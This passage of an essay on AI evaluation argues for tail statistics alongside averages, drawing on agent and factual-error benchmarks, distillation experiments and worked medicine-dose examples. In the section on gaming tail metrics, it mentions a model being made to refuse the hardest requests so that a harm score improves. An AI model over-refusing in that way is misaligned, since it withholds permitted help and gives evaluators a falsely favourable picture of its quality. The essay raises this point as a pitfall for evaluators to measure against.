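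Updating a model can have a similar effect. When Faghih and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason before answering, the models' MMLU accuracy fell by 3.0 points on average, but the share of questions they got right in every wording fell by 10.9 points.

Agents may differ even more. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 professional tasks, in fields such as banking and law, and 25 tasks that span several software applications. Each task had twelve altered versions, which removed, added or falsified information the agent reads but left a way to succeed. The table shows five of the ten models.

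| Model | Professional tasks, original | Professional tasks, altered | Software tasks, original | Software tasks, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |

On the professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell 41 points, from first of the ten models to seventh. Its original four-point lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro amounts to one task out of 25 and may be luck, but luck is a much less likely explanation for the fall. Xu and colleagues conclude that clean scores are a poor guide to how much a model will lose. This is true of the percentage lost, but on the software tasks the clean scores predicted the final order almost perfectly, and none of the ten models overtook one with a higher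 clean score.

A tester can therefore use averages to draw up a shortlist, and spend the budget for tail tests on the few models that remain.

### Would a properly weighted mean be enough?

An economist might object that tail statistics are a clumsy substitute for a better mean. If someone could list every kind of failure, the sum to minimise would be

expected harm = the sum of probability × harm over all kinds of failure

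This mean already includes the tail at its full weight, so a separate tail statistic would add nothing for someone who cares only about total harm and knows all the terms in the mean.

The objection is right as far as it goes, and often even rough weights are enough. Suppose that a model D answers 95 of 100 questions about medicines perfectly, gets one mostly wrong with a score of 0.20, and recommends a dangerous dose on the other four. Its mean is 0.952, which is 0.112 higher than model A's. Let w be the extra harm that a dangerous dose does beyond being a worthless answer, measured in units of the gap between a worthless answer and a perfect one. D loses its advantage when

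0.04 × w = 0.112, so w = 2.8

Nobody needs a precise figure to decide that a dangerous dose is worse than that, so a weighted mean would favour A.

The calculation is much harder for rare failures. If D had the same advantage of 0.112 but recommended a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers, w would have to exceed 1,120 for A to be better. If D did so once in a million answers, w would have to exceed 112,000. A tester who has seen 3,000 answers without a dangerous dose can rule out rates above about 0.1 per cent, but can't tell these two rates apart. The weighted mean then depends on the probability of a dangerous dose multiplied by its harm, and nobody has measured either.

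Common, mild errors are a poor guide to how often a model makes severe ones. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) gave 21 open-weight models 10,000 factual questions and had other language models rate the severity of each error, up to 4 for a confident invention. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6 per cent of the questions. In the upper part of the scale, however, errors became about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. Wang also used each model's errors on easy questions to forecast how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The forecast was within a factor of 1.5 for four models and too low for the other 17, because errors of every severity were more common on the hard questions.

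The failed forecast is stronger evidence than the difference in steepness. When Wang merged the nine severity levels into five, the models' new ranking by steepness had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original. In toxicity ratings, Zhou found no pair of models for which the shape of the tail reliably added information beyond the mean and tail average.

Published weights also reflect somebody's judgement. In their safety score, Rabanser and colleagues give a minor violation a weight of 0.25 and a severe one a weight of 1. An agent with one severe violation in 100 tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with four minor violations. They treat any decline in this score as a breach of a hard constraint.

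The formula also gives the same total whether ten bad answers go to one patient or are spread across ten, unless the weights rise with each repeated failure. It doesn't account for attackers, who will change the probabilities after studying the model.

### When a bad tail misleads about ordinary quality

A tail can also be bad in a way that users hardly notice. *When Mean CE Fails* describes an experiment in which small "student" models were trained to write children's stories by imitating a "teacher" model of the same size. Some students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for every next token, and others on only the probabilities of the most likely few. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the students' stories from 1 to 5. The penalties in the table are cross-entropy on stories held back from training, so lower is better.

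| Model | Mean penalty | Median penalty | 95th percentile | Story rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 15 tokens | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top five tokens | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The student trained on only the top five tokens had the worst mean and the worst tail, but the best median and the highest rating. Its lead is statistically significant over the student trained on every token, but not over the teacher. Across 15 saved versions of the teacher and students, the story rating had a correlation of −0.94 with the median penalty and −0.22 with the mean penalty, where −1 would be a perfect match.

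A likely explanation is that this student model never learned unusual words. It receives an enormous penalty whenever one appears in a test story, but it can write a simple story without them. Those penalties measure how well the model predicts existing text and are a poor guide to the text it produces. Testers should therefore calculate tail statistics on the responses that users receive, wherever they can grade them.

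The result doesn't justify preferring the median in general. For models that learned directly from text, without a teacher, the mean tracked the ratings as well as the median did. In a second experiment, a model learned 120 invented facts over 12 passes through its training data. After the fourth pass, the mean penalty rose by 60 per cent while accuracy fell from 87.7 to 84.8 per cent, so the mean greatly exaggerated the decline. But the median was lowest after the last pass, and choosing a version by the median would have given a worse model than choosing by the mean or the 95th percentile.

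The largest penalties in that experiment also reflected a real weakness. Most came from fill-in-the-blank wordings, where the model tended to write a question mark instead of the right name, even though it could answer other questions about the same facts.

Medians are a bad choice for costs that add up. When Xu and colleagues altered the tasks they gave to Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High model, the median number of tokens per successful run barely changed, but the mean rose by 73 per cent because a few runs became very long. The operator has to pay for those long runs as well as the typical ones.

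### The price of a better worst case

Training for the worst case can lower the average, sometimes by so much that the worst case gets worse as well. Taori and colleagues separate two meanings of "more robust":

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − the accuracy that the model's ordinary score would predict

relative robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − the accuracy of the same model without the robustness training

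One of their tests takes the worst result among neighbouring frames of a video. By the first measure, models trained on images altered to fool them scored an average of 6.7 points higher than their ordinary accuracy predicted. By the second, those based on ResNet-50, a common design, scored an average of 8.5 points lower than the version with ordinary training. The robustness training had narrowed the gap between ordinary and worst frames mainly by making the models worse on ordinary ones. Other trade-offs are better. The bird classifier, for example, lost about four points of average accuracy but gained 26 on its worst group.

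A developer can also improve a published tail metric without making the model more useful. For example, the model could refuse the hardest requests, so the over-refusal rate belongs next to any measure of harm. The fifth percentile doesn't reflect how bad the answers below it are, and the tail average leaves out the other 95 answers in 100. If the average score of the worst five rose from 0.20 to 0.30 while that of the other 95 fell from 0.91 to 0.80, the tail average would show only the improvement.

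### A floor on the tail, then the average

One way to solve both problems is to set a minimum for the tail statistic and choose the model with the highest average among those that meet it. Once a model meets the minimum, its developer has no reason to sacrifice average quality to improve the tail further.

In a single combined score, a high average can make up for a terrible tail. Suppose a buyer gives 90 per cent of the weight to the mean and 10 per cent to the average of the worst five per cent of answers. Model A scores 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.831. Model D, which gave four dangerous doses in 100 answers, scores 0.9 × 0.952 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.861, so it ranks higher. A floor of 0.50 on the tail average would exclude D whatever its mean.

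Floors have drawbacks too. A model at 0.49 is hardly worse than one at 0.51, and chance can put either on the wrong side of the floor, so a cautious buyer would require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above it. Someone also has to choose the floor, which is a simpler version of the problem of choosing weights. But a hospital can more easily say what it will never accept than assign a weight to every kind of mistake.

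The right floor depends on how a model is used. Suppose that models A and B, which have the same mean of 0.84, both write product descriptions, each with the same spread of scores as it had on the medicines test. An editor reads every draft and replaces any that scores below 0.50 with her own, which she values at 0.50 after allowing for her time. A is still worth 0.84 per description, but B is now worth (90 × 0.92 + 10 × 0.50) / 100 = 0.878. She should choose B, and she needs no floor because her replacements already provide one. If the shop published the drafts unread, it would need a floor, because a wrong statement about allergens could do serious harm.

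Suppose a service that answers patients directly requires a model's worst five answers to average at least 0.50. A passes, at 0.75, and B fails, at 0.04. Since their means are equal, choosing A doesn't lower average quality. But passing doesn't show that A is safe enough to release. By the rule of three, a hundred answers without a dangerous dose are compatible with a dangerous-dose rate of up to about 3 per cent, or up to about 300 dangerous doses for a service that answers 10,000 questions a day.

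Human review can change the floor a model has to meet. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. B gives sound answers 90 per cent of the time. If a pharmacist checked every answer and caught 95 per cent of the dangerous doses, two in every 1,000 answers would still give a patient a dangerous dose. To reduce that to one in 1,000, the pharmacist could miss no more than one dangerous dose in 40.
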